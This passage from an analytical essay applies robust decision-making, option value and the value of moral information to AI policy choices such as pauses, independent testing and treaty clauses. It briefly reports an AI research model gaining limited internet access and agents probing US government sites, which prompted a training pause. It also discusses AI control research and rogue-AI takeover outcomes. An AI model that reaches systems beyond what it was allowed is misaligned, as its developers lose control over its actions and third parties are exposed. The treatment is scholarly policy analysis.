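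The share of combinations in which the pause comes first is not a probability, so it isn't enough to show that the pause is the best choice. It is more useful to know when each option does badly. The pause does net harm only if the curtailed-potential definition has at least 44 per cent of the weight and the risk of stagnation under the pause is above 17 per cent. Testing never does net harm on the original forecast. It can trail the best option by more than two points, but only if the curtailed-potential definition has less than a quarter of the weight.

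The pause fails because it might never end, which suggests redesigning it to lapse. The lapsing pause scores +4, +5 and +1.

| Option | Share of weightings where it comes first, original list | With the lapsing pause added |
|---|---|---|
| Central project | 4% | 1% |
| Long pause | 55% | 25% |
| Independent testing | 40% | 6% |
| Lapsing pause | – | 68% |

The lapsing pause ranks first at every weighting within the adviser's ranges. Its largest regret under any single definition is 2. An option's gap behind the best one is always widest when one definition has all the weight, so the lapsing pause trails by at most two points at any weighting. Adding the world authority raises its largest regret to 5, which is still the smallest on the list.

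The process then repeats, starting with a search for ways the new option could fail. Suppose legislators renew the pause every time, out of habit or because the agency that runs it lobbies well, and stagnation returns to 22 per cent. The scores become +4, +5 and −7, so the lapsing pause is no better than the original under any definition and worse under two. The next version needs a renewal rule that is hard to satisfy by default.

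The method is also useful politically, because people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the conditions under which an option fails. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that using several models at once and involving the people affected could repair the broken conversation between experts, officials and the public.

### Robust options in AI policy

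CFG, a European think tank, published the fullest recent application to AI, *AI Preparedness*, in 2026. It starts from five futures: progress slows, a few firms dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate after an incident, or AI systems automate their own improvement. Seven staff members independently scored more than forty policies for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how well each would perform in each future. They kept the twenty that did well in all five futures.

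Six of the twenty count as very urgent, including AI-powered cyber defence, hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and funding basic safety research. A jointly governed research institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory, would matter most if there is a race or a round of diplomacy, but CFG expects it to be worth having even if progress slows. Partnerships with Canada, Japan and other middle powers rate only moderately in the scenario where AI improves itself, because diplomacy would be too slow.

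CFG acknowledges that these are expert judgements, not the output of a quantitative model. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven evaluators saw serious downsides in a particular future or thought the policy's value depended heavily on which future arrived. It did not treat a mark as a reason to drop the policy. A policy that only two evaluators expected to backfire could therefore go unmarked, even though someone applying maximin would want to consider their concerns first.

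The five futures differ in their facts, but CFG measures success in all of them by Europe's strategic position. The adviser needs policies that are robust across definitions of catastrophe. Zones with fast permits for data centres might strengthen Europe in all five futures but also raise the risk of extinction, if the extra computing speeds up a race. She could borrow the list of twenty policies, but she would have to forecast the five outcomes for each one and score it under each definition.

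American discussions often use the phrase "no-regrets". *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol that asked what no-regrets actions the government could take against misuse, proliferation and loss of control. In Savage's sense, an option has no regret only if it is the best available under every definition, and no option in the running example comes close. Officials usually mean only that an action is worth taking whatever turns out to be true. Testing meets this weaker standard, even though its regret can reach five points.

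*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use robust decision-making. The US emergency agency FEMA already works out which capabilities it would need across a wide set of disasters, and the paper argues that governments could do the same for AI. The resulting list would be far too long to fund in full, so the paper proposes favouring capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. It warns that without a process like this, governments tend to react to whichever risk is in the news.

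*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* reports no known example of anyone in AI governance running policies through thousands of simulated futures, and proposes an open-source model for doing so. One danger of the proposal is that several think tanks might adapt the same model and could then all miss the same thing. At present their mistakes are partly independent, so one group may be ready for a shock that surprises the others.

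### How good is good enough

Lempert and Popper call an action robust if it promises to do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. Philosophers call the corresponding rule *robust satisficing*, which means choosing an option that is good enough across a wide range of assumptions. Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined it as a rule for long-term policy, and they raise two challenges. The rule may depend on probabilities that its users say they lack, and it is unclear why anyone should settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the most robust one.

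Both challenges appear in the running example once the adviser defines "good enough". The table shows the share of all weightings at which each option's average score reaches a threshold.

| Option | At least +1 | At least +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Central project | 16% | 9% |
| Long pause | 67% | 55% |
| Independent testing | 100% | 0% |
| Lapsing pause | 100% | 92% |

With a threshold of +1, testing is perfectly robust and the long pause isn't, but with a threshold of +2, testing fails at practically every weighting. The rule doesn't specify which threshold to use. The percentages also count every combination of weights equally, including the one that puts 98 per cent on a single definition, which is hard to justify without assuming that all the combinations are equally likely.

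Mogensen and Thorstad also use voting theory to defend the rule. Each set of assumptions can be treated as a voter who approves of every option that is good enough, as in approval voting, and the option with the most approvals is chosen. This makes the rule easier to understand, but somebody still has to decide which assumptions get a vote. For example, if half the runs of a simulation assume that China ignores the pause, the programmer chose that share.

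### Ranges of credence

An adviser who can give ranges for her weights has information that these rules don't use. Philosophers call a credence that is a range *imprecise*. The standard way to use imprecise credences is to compute each option's average score at every combination of weights the ranges allow, and to call one option better than another only if it scores higher at all of them. Testing scores between +1.5 and +1.7, so it is better than the central project, which scores between −2 and 0. The pause scores between +1.0 and +3.4. Depending on the weights, it scores anywhere from 0.6 below testing to 1.8 above it, so neither counts as better.

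The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one should make it the better option. But if testing improves by 0.1 under every definition, the difference ranges from 0.7 in its favour to 1.7 against it, and the adviser still can't rank the two. Options related in this way are called *incomparable*.

Treating options as incomparable lets her be honest about what she doesn't know, but she can lose out if she makes several choices in a row. She may swap the improved testing scheme for the pause, since neither is better, and later swap the pause for the original testing scheme for the same reason. She is then 0.1 points worse off under every definition than when she started. She can avoid this by remembering what she turned down earlier, but then her choice depends on her history as well as her current options.

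She could also break the deadlock by applying one of the cautious rules to the ranges, but the two rules give different answers. Under maximin she would choose testing, because its lowest average is +1.5 and the pause's is +1.0. Under minimax regret she would choose the pause, because it never falls more than 0.6 behind, while testing can fall 1.8 behind. She chose testing under both rules when she had no information about the weights, so even rough ranges are enough to change the result under one of them. This probably gives her more reason to use the ranges than to trust either rule without them.

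### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All of these rules assume that the adviser can list what might be true. As Dominitz and Manski put it, decision theory deals with "known unknowns". They add that a list that is too short makes some options look dominated when they aren't. For example, the adviser could rule out doing nothing only because extinction wouldn't be good under any of her definitions.

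The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that, if the aim is to do good impartially over the whole future, this problem is severe enough to leave undetermined whether AI safety work does more good than harm. He calls the problem *unawareness*. Any outcome people can name, such as "a misaligned AI takes over", covers an enormous variety of possible worlds, some much better than others. There are also possibilities that nobody has imagined. The evidence doesn't justify any single way of assigning probabilities and values to all this, so an intervention's expected value should be estimated as a wide set of numbers. He concludes that two options are incomparable unless one has a higher expected value than the other under every reasonable assignment.

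His case study is research on AI control, which means methods for preventing harm from AI systems even if their aims are bad. He sorts the long-run future into four outcomes and gives ranges, which he describes as wild guesses, for how control research changes the chance of each and for what each is worth. Two estimates from within those ranges are:

| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
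|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI locks in its values and settles space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans do so | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans do so | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The only difference is how well the benevolent humans do. They might reflect carefully before fixing their values, or people might be unusually stubborn about philosophy. In another pair of estimates, the values stay the same but the effect on the risk of a rogue takeover changes, and the sign flips again. Control research might lower that risk by half a point, or raise it by half a point because companies grow complacent.

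DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out. That assumption would be reasonable if people discovered possibilities at random, but they notice the ones that interest them or their friends, and nobody knows in which direction this biases the sample.

In a different reply, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept that credences about the far future may be imprecise, but doubt that any reasonable range includes the view that work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate the ways such work can backfire. The dispute is therefore about how far careful people can narrow the ranges. In DiGiovanni's first example, control research does good if the benevolent future is worth more than about 1.4, and he allows values from 0.2 to 2. Someone who could defend a minimum of 1.5 would show that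 control research does good in that example, but would leave the others unsettled.

Some critics say this kind of argument proves too much, since almost any act might change the far future. A driver who stops for a pedestrian can't foresee the consequences for the year 3000 either. But DiGiovanni's conclusion is limited to impartial reasons, so the driver still has ordinary reasons to stop. An adviser also has ordinary reasons to act, because officials owe something to people alive now, and a test that stops a dangerous model next year helps those people whatever happens later.

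The argument also gives her no reason to do nothing. The far-future effects of the baseline are as unclear as those of the pause, and if the options really are incomparable, leaving her budget unspent is no more cautious than spending it. She also shouldn't respond by spreading her money over every cause. Diversifying makes sense if she thinks each of several projects probably does some good. If she has no idea whether a project helps or harms, she has no more reason to give it a tenth of her budget than to spend that tenth opposing it.

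### The cost of playing safe

Even without unknown possibilities, an option can look robust mainly because it does very little. In the adviser's forecast, testing still leaves a 9 per cent risk of extinction and a 28 per cent risk of catastrophe under the disempowerment definition. The pause would cut the risk of catastrophe under that definition to 23 per cent.

Maximin makes this hard to see. If the testing scheme were a tenth of its size and scored +0.1, +0.2 and +0.2, she would still choose it over everything else on the original list. Minimax regret does penalise options that achieve little, because a missed gain counts as regret. If the scheme achieves less than half of its forecast gains, the pause has the lower maximum regret and she switches to it.

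Robust decision-making can also favour stronger action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared climate policies across 100 different model structures and found that the policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts emissions faster. Minimax regret favours acting quickly if delay is disastrous in some models and acting too fast is not nearly as bad in any of them. An adviser might also favour stronger action on AI if they thought that the baseline risks were much higher than 10 per cent each and that a strong intervention could remove most of them.

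Testing is also safe only if her forecast is right. If false assurance lowered testing's scores to −1, 0 and 0, she would do nothing under maximin and choose the pause under minimax regret. Before she recommends testing as the option that holds up under every definition, she should find out what companies do when a model passes the tests.

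## Acting now or keeping options open

The rules so far rank the options as though the adviser had to choose now and could not change her choice later. She could instead wait until she knows more about which definition is right. Whether waiting helps depends on what she can expect to learn and how much damage the delay does.

### A forest and a ring road

*Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Economists developed the idea in 1974 for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) began *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain things as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will take irreversible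 steps too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

An example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. Suppose people can keep a forest or permanently clear it for farming. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it contains very valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. Clearing it now is worth 200, and clearing it later, once they know whether it contains the information, is worth 140.

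- Clear now: 200
- Keep for good: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190
- Wait, then choose: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230

An ordinary cost-benefit study compares only the first two figures, so it favors clearing the forest. Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing, because the owners can keep the forest if it proves precious and farm the land if it doesn't. The result doesn't depend on the owners being cautious, since all three figures are plain averages.

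Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) expresses option value as the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation. The first term is the average result for someone who learns and then picks the best option, and the second is the best average available to someone who never learns. (He compares waiting with keeping the forest and learning nothing, so his figure here would be 230 − 190 = 40.) The difference can't be negative, because anyone who learns something can ignore it. But it is positive only if people will learn something and can still act on it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had planned as if no one would learn anything.

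Option value also differs from the value of the knowledge itself. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value can't exceed the value of the knowledge. If the owners could learn the truth about the forest today, they would average 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 200 = 260, a gain of 60, because they wouldn't lose a season's crops while they waited.

There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the price respondents put on giving up a year's chance to learn was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

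*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the bias towards flexibility holds more widely than economists recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. For example, a community that badly needs this year's harvest may be right to clear some of the forest.

### What waiting is worth in the running example

Suppose that the adviser will know which definition is right before she has to choose. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, she expects to pick the central project 40 per cent of the time, the long pause 30 per cent and independent testing 30 per cent, each time under the definition that favours it:

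0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.7

If she commits today, her best choice is the long pause, which averages 2.2 points. Waiting averages 4.7 without any loss from delay, so the option value is 2.5 points. Since 2.2 ÷ 4.7 is about 0.47, waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than about 53 per cent of the value of whatever she chooses later.

That assumes a great deal about moral philosophy. People have argued for centuries about whether self-government matters for its own sake, and nobody has announced a date for the answer. Even if the adviser became sure, the minister might not listen. Let q be the chance that the knowledge arrives and somebody acts on it. If it doesn't arrive, she chooses the pause late. Before allowing for losses from delay, waiting is then worth

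q × 4.7 + (1 − q) × 2.2 = 2.2 + 2.5q

| Chance that knowledge arrives and is acted on | Expected result of waiting, before losses | Largest loss at which waiting still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.7 | 53% |
| 50% | 3.45 | 36% |
| 20% | 2.7 | 19% |
| 5% | 2.33 | 5% |

At 20 per cent, a delay that costs a fifth of the later measure's effect is already too expensive.

A good compromise further weakens the case for waiting. The pause that lapses unless legislators renew it averages +3.4, and it doesn't change the 4.7 because it isn't the best option under any single definition. Adding that pause to the list lowers the limit from 53 to 28 per cent if the knowledge is certain to arrive, and from 19 to 7 per cent if it has only a 20 per cent chance of arriving.

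### Preserving the ability to choose

In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom (2013) applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. He suggests that our present ideas about value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes for humanity. If so, he argues, we have a strong reason to protect, and if possible strengthen, our ability to work out what is valuable and guide the future towards it.

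Bostrom wants future people to have much better judgement, more technology and resources, and more ability to solve global problems together, without their values being corrupted. That requires much more than keeping things as they are. A permanent pause would fail his test because people would never gain the resources and technology. A central project might help people act together, but it could corrupt their values if the few who ran it stopped listening to anybody else.

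He also gives a reason to distrust plans that settle the future early. If a completely reliable genie offered to grant humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on one, people could still choose badly, because the future that looked best at the time might turn out to be dismal. A central project that wrote a permanent constitution for the world in its first year would run the same risk, even if its founders were honest and everyone had voted for the text.

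### Whether survival comes first

A simpler and appealing rule would be to always put preventing extinction first. The argument is that extinction is the only mistake nobody can correct, whereas survivors can later work out which definition of catastrophe was right and repair what they got wrong. Even people who fear that humanity's future will be bad can accept this argument, because a civilisation that survives could still decide to end itself later.

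Bostrom himself draws the broader conclusion that keeping our options alive means preventing *any* existential catastrophe. He includes futures that are "dismally and irremediably flawed", where "irremediably" means that nobody could feasibly put them right. If irreversibility is part of what makes these outcomes catastrophes, it can't be a reason to rank extinction above the others. In the adviser's forecast, permanent AI rule and permanent rule by a few are as irreversible as extinction.

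She can check how survival-first reasoning affects her ranking. Open flourishing is the only one of her five outcomes in which people at large can still change course. The central project makes survival more likely but lowers the chance of open flourishing from 60 to 55 per cent, while testing raises it to 62 per cent. Anyone who wants to preserve options should therefore rank by the curtailed-potential scores, even if they put most credence in the extinction definition.

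A defender of survival-first could reply that permanent rulers have options too, and may use them well. Let w be the chance that they end up doing what a free and well-informed humanity would have done. The chance of a future that somebody steers well is then at most

central project = 55 + 30w
independent testing = 62 + 19w

and the central project wins only if w is above 7/11, or about 64 per cent. The rulers need to be both able and willing, so if those two chances are independent, 80 per cent for each is barely enough.

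*Beyond Existential Risk* gives grounds for doubting both. Future rulers might not care what is valuable, like the dictator described earlier. Or they might care, but earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on it, as could happen to a ruler who inherits an AI system built to enforce his grandfather's constitution. People are also least likely to have the chance to correct mistakes when that chance would be most valuable. For example, the tyrants themselves would be the people entitled to end a tyranny so cruel that extinction would be better.

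Time might help the defender more than goodwill does. Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely it is that civilisation stays on a plateau or keeps collapsing and recovering. But he allows that either pattern could end in permanent collapse as well as in a rise to a higher level of technology. His argument is also about levels of technology, so it doesn't show that a regime which kept improving its technology would ever lose power. And the adviser has already allowed for regimes that fall, because she sorts each future by how it ends.

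A small part of the survival-first argument holds up. Extinction leaves no chance of a good outcome, while permanent rule by a few leaves a chance of w. If w is 10 per cent, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to open flourishing raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 point, while moving it from permanent rule raises that chance by 0.9 points. This is a reason to prefer reducing extinction when both take the same resources, but not to accept twelve extra points of rule by a few in return for five fewer of extinction.

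### How to score reversibility

The sums above assume that an option adopted today stays in force. Some options don't have to, and an adviser who adopts one of those can act now and still correct herself. For each measure she can ask:

1. What would it cost to undo?
2. Who could undo it?
3. How long will they have the chance?
4. Will the measure create groups that defend it?

It is better to turn the answers into one probability than to award points and add them up, since no amount of cheapness helps if nobody has the power to act. For the long pause, she might put 90 per cent on legislators still having the power to end it, 70 per cent on their being willing to pay the cost and face down the agency that runs it, and 80 per cent on their moving in time. Taking each figure as given the ones before it,

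0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.5

So if the pause proves to be a mistake, there is about a 50 per cent chance that somebody replaces it. The next table adds invented figures for the other options. It assumes that the adviser learns the right definition soon after she acts, and that a replacement works as well as if she had chosen it at the start. In the last column, she has only a 20 per cent chance of learning the definition.

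| Option adopted now | Average if nobody reconsiders | Chance of replacing it if it proves wrong | Result if she learns | Result with a 20% chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central project | −1.0 | 10% | −0.43 | −0.89 |
| Long pause | +2.2 | 50% | +3.45 | +2.45 |
| Independent testing | +1.6 | 90% | +4.39 | +2.16 |
| Lapsing pause | +3.4 | 80% | +4.44 | +3.61 |

Testing ranks above the long pause if she expects to learn more, because a government can easily replace testing with something stronger. If she probably won't learn more, that flexibility is worth little and the pause ranks above testing again. To avoid counting the chance of reconsidering twice, she has to read the original forecast as what happens if nobody reconsiders. If the 22 per cent for stagnation under the pause already assumes that legislators sometimes reconsider, the table makes the pause look better than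 it should.

### Four measures compared

The four questions give very different answers for measures that people often discuss together.

| Measure | Cost of undoing it | Who can undo it | How long the chance lasts | Who would defend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training pause at one company | almost none | the company | throughout the pause | hardly anyone |
| Treaty with a reauthorisation clause | low at the renewal date | governments, by not renewing | it returns at every renewal | the treaty's staff and the states that gain from it |
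| Permanent world body | very high | member states, while they are still stronger than it | perhaps only the early years | its officials, and everyone who relies on it for protection |
| Release of model weights | no payment would be enough | nobody, once copies spread | hours or days | users and firms that build on the model |

OpenAI's pause of September 2026 is a clear case of the first. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and started again on 1 October. It was the second halt in three months. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again. According to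 Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access.

This pause could hardly lock anything in. It lasted eleven days, which OpenAI used to fix a particular fault. But it was also weak protection, because OpenAI could end the pause whenever it chose. The company judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough and told the public about the restart three weeks later. Its rivals didn't have to stop. An adviser who gives a measure credit for being easy to undo should check that she isn't also assuming in her forecast that it will hold when somebody wants to break it.

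A *reauthorisation clause* is meant to let the parties to a treaty act now and still keep their options open. It binds them until a fixed date, when the treaty lapses unless they renew it. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends such clauses for major international laws and treaties, particularly those on the rights of digital beings and on resources in space, where an early decision could last a very long time. Whether the clause works depends on the rule for renewal. A treaty that renews automatically unless someone objects is permanent in practice. But if renewal requires every government's consent, one government can end the treaty by refusing, possibly when people most need its protection.

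Governments can also use a renewal date to make an agreement permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a provision that its members would decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That may well have been wise, but an adviser who relies on a renewal clause should allow for the chance that the parties will do the same.

A permanent world body scores badly on all four questions, but a clause could change whether it is worth having. Take the strong world government that removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction and makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. Let r be the chance that people dissolve it once the danger has passed, and ignore what they lose in the meantime, which is tiny compared with the whole future. The government does net good if

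0.05 × (1 − r) < 0.01, so r > 0.8

The adviser would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that a body strong enough to stop every terrorist on Earth would disband when asked. An end date in its charter helps only if someone outside the body can enforce it.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, much like clearing a forest. A company that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they're public, because anyone may have made a copy. Publishing may still be the right choice, since secrecy can help a small group keep an advantage long enough to make it permanent, and the weights of a weak model matter little once better ones exist. An irreversible step deserves extra caution in proportion to how much it changes the long run.

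### What delay makes irreversible

Waiting leaves the trees standing in the forest example, but waiting on AI policy lets companies keep training models, which may leave fewer choices later. OECD makes this point about global warming, where postponing controls avoids irreversible spending but allows warming that may be just as irreversible, so an analyst has to weigh both. The same holds for a government that postpones a pause. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports, so an American adviser who waits can't assume that development will stop in the meantime.

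Delay can damage some options more than others. Suppose that after two years the hardware for training dangerous models is so widespread that nobody can enforce a long pause, while the central project and testing remain as effective as before. If the adviser is certain to learn the right definition by then, she expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.2 from waiting, which is more than the 2.2 she could expect by acting at the start. If she has only a 20 per cent chance of learning it, she expects 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.92, which is less than 2.2, so she should start the pause immediately.

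She can reduce the damage by adopting something easy to replace while she waits. Say that a delay costs a later measure the share d of its effect, and that testing in the meantime earns the same share of its own. If she is sure to learn, the total is

d × 1.6 + (1 − d) × 4.7

which stays above 2.2 until d reaches about 81 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if she does nothing in the meantime. With a 20 per cent chance of learning, the limit rises from 19 per cent to about 45. This works only if testing really is easy to replace, and if officials who have a testing scheme don't decide that they have dealt with the problem.

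Before she recommends waiting, the adviser should write down what she hopes to learn, who will find it out and by what date, and which option takes effect if they fail. If each year of delay reduces a later measure's effect by a tenth and the chance of learning is 20 per cent, a government that does nothing in the meantime should wait no more than about 22 months, while one that runs a testing scheme can wait about four and a half years.

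## What it is worth to clarify the definitions first

An adviser who waits has to decide what to study in the meantime and how much to spend on it. The *value of information* is how much her expected result improves if she learns something before she chooses. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, certainty about the right definition would raise her average from 2.2 points to 4.7, ignoring any loss from delay. That 2.5-point gain is more than the long pause achieves on its own. But nobody can give her certainty on a moral question, so she also needs to know how much a fallible answer would improve her expected result.

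### A panel that is right four times in five

Suppose a panel of philosophers will tell the person ranking the interventions whether the curtailed-potential definition is right. The panel has an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly, whether the definition is right or wrong. Its answer won't help her choose between the other two definitions.

1. The chance that the panel answers yes is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so the chance of a no is 0.62.
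2. After a yes, her credence in the extinction definition is 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.211. For disempowerment it is 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.158, and for curtailed potential 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.632.
3. After a no, the same three credences are 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.516, 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.387 and 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.097.
4. She averages the scores again with the new credences:

| Panel's answer | Central project | Long pause | Independent testing |
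|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −2.89 | −1.21 | **+1.79** |
| No | +0.16 | **+4.29** | +1.48 |

5. She chooses testing after a yes and the pause after a no, so she expects 0.38 × 1.79 + 0.62 × 4.29 = 3.34.
6. The panel's answer is worth 3.34 − 2.2 = 1.14 points.

The answer helps her only if it is yes, because after a no she chooses the pause, as she would have done anyway. After a yes she switches to testing, which is then 3 points better than the pause, so the expected gain is 0.38 × 3 = 1.14 points.

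Information has value only if some possible finding would change the choice. Suppose her weights were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A yes from the panel would raise her credence in curtailed potential from 0.1 to about 0.31, and the pause would still lead testing, 2.15 to 1.62. She would choose the pause whatever the panel said, so its answer would have no value for this decision.

An answer can also be too unreliable to matter. At the original weights, a panel that is right with probability a is worth

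4.8a − 2.7 points

as long as that is above zero, which requires a to be above about 56 per cent. A panel that is right 55 per cent of the time does slightly better than a coin, but she should ignore its answer.

The value of the panel's answer also depends on what else is on her list. If she adds the lapsing pause, which averages +3.4, it scores higher than testing when the panel answers yes and slightly lower than the long pause when the panel answers no. She then expects 3.52 with the panel's help, so the answer is worth only 0.12 points. Drafting the lapsing pause gained her 1.2 points, slightly more than the panel's answer would have been worth if the lapsing pause were not on the list. An adviser who can afford to hire either a philosopher or a good legislative drafter for the year should probably start with the drafter.

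### What philosophers have estimated

Decision analysts have long calculated the value of facts in this way. *Moral Uncertainty* extends the method to *moral information*, which covers anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, including arguments and experiences.

In its main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. If she spends it on bed nets against malaria, people gain 100,000 years of healthy life. If she spends it on campaigns against battery cages, 380 million hens each live outside a cage for about a year. She is 99 per cent sure that a hen's year outside a cage has no value, and gives 1 per cent credence to it being worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns are then worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 380 million = 38,000 healthy human years in expectation, so she funds bed nets.

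If she could learn the truth first, there is a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and gain 3.7 million years. That makes the knowledge worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of bed nets. If the research has to come out of the original $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to about 27 per cent of it. The credences in the book's example are ones that the leaders of a large foundation, the Open Philanthropy Project, might once have held. According to the book, philanthropists and governments almost never pay for moral evidence.

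The 27 per cent figure assumes perfect knowledge. If the panel were right 80 per cent of the time, a yes would raise her credence that the hens count from 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent. She would still switch, because the campaigns would then be worth about 148,000 years. But most yes answers would be wrong, and the information would be worth 9,800 years, or just under $1 million. If the panel were right less than about 73 per cent of the time, its answer would be worth nothing to her. Allowing for researchers' mistakes can therefore cut the estimated value of moral research by three quarters, or to zero.

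There seem to be no reliable estimates of what clarifying the definitions is worth in real decisions. *Calculating the cost-effectiveness of research into foundational moral questions*, a foundation's request for research proposals, describes the cost-effectiveness of that research as unclear. One project it suggests is to calculate the expected value lost from not knowing which moral theory is correct.

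Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, shows that someone who averages over theories in the most obvious way can end up refusing free knowledge. Rita can keep a sticker, worth 32 to her, or give it up for a coin toss that may win her a mug worth 96. The toss is worth 48 on the ordinary theory of rational choice and 24 on a risk-averse theory. She thinks each theory equally likely, so the toss averages 36 and she takes it. Now an oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct. Asking and then following the correct theory is worth 40 on the ordinary theory and 22 on the risk-averse one. The average is 31, lower than the 36 for tossing the coin or the 32 for keeping the sticker, so she refuses the oracle's offer.

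The mistake is to use each theory to rate what Rita would do if that theory were false. Russell fixes this by counting a theory's rating only when that theory is correct. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 32 = 40, and she asks the oracle.

The same mistake would mislead the adviser. If she used each definition to rate everything she might do after learning the truth, she would be rating a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the central project and 30 per cent each of the pause and testing. That lottery averages 0.74 points, well below the 2.2 she gets without learning the truth. The 4.7 is right because it uses each definition only where that definition is correct. Russell also proves that always wanting to know the truth about values can conflict with always wanting to know the facts. That conflict doesn't arise here, because the adviser averages over probabilities in the ordinary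 way under all three definitions.

### Three doubts

Few of the big debates in philosophy have ever ended, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) remark in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, but a study can be useful without ending the debate. It only has to move the adviser's credence in curtailed potential past about 0.36, the point at which testing ranks above the pause. Suppose she expects a year's reading to leave that credence at either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability. She would still be very unsure, but the reading would be worth about 0.24 points.

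The objection that nobody can measure a philosopher's accuracy is harder to answer. If a weather forecaster claims to be right 80 per cent of the time, we can check her forecasts against the weather, but we have no similar way to check judgements about the value of self-government. The 80 per cent in the example is therefore a guess, and at 70 per cent the panel would be worth 0.66 points, a little over half as much. Cooper and colleagues think that people can at least judge *arguments*, since both sides of a debate often agree on which ones are important. That helps the adviser discard bad reasons for a definition, but she still doesn't know how often people with good reasons reach the truth.

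She could instead check how far her credences have moved in the past. If they have stayed within a few percentage points of where they started over ten years of reading, another year of it probably won't change her recommendation.

The third doubt is that an adviser who bargains between definitions, instead of averaging over them, needs a separate argument for doing research at all. Suppose that failure to agree means doing nothing, and that the definitions' representatives are considering a plan to find out which definition is right and act on it. If they use the adviser's credences, they face the 40/30/30 lottery again, which scores −2.9 under the curtailed-potential definition, so that definition's representative vetoes the inquiry. If each representative is instead certain that the inquiry will prove him right, all three vote for it. Under the moral marketplace that Kaczmarek and colleagues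 propose, a finding would transfer part of the budget from one representative to another. A representative who uses the adviser's credences expects to gain as much as he loses, so he has no obvious reason to pay for the inquiry.

### Philosophy, polling or forecasting

Conceptual work is the most direct way to learn which definition is right. It can also show that two definitions differ only in wording, or that a view should be split. Surveys are useful mainly if the weights are meant to represent other people's views. Suppose an official wants her weights to match the public's. She thinks the public's weight on curtailed potential is equally likely to be 15 or 45 per cent, with the rest divided as before. Learning the correct figure from a survey would be worth about half a point.

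Forecasting what the disputed futures would contain leaves the definitions alone and improves the probabilities. The 22 per cent chance of stagnation under the long pause could be an average of two equally likely cases. In one, people find ways to reach most of what was possible without the most capable AI, and the figure is 10 per cent. In the other they don't, and it is 34. The pause then averages +5.8 in the first case and −1.4 in the second. An adviser who knew which case was real would choose the pause in the first and testing in the second:

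0.5 × 5.8 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.7

so a perfect forecast is worth 1.5 points. One that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.78.

If the two are equally accurate, the philosophers' panel is worth more, at 1.14 points. But forecasters can practise on questions that have answers and find out how accurate they are. If the panel were right less than about 72 per cent of the time, the adviser would do better to hire the forecasters.

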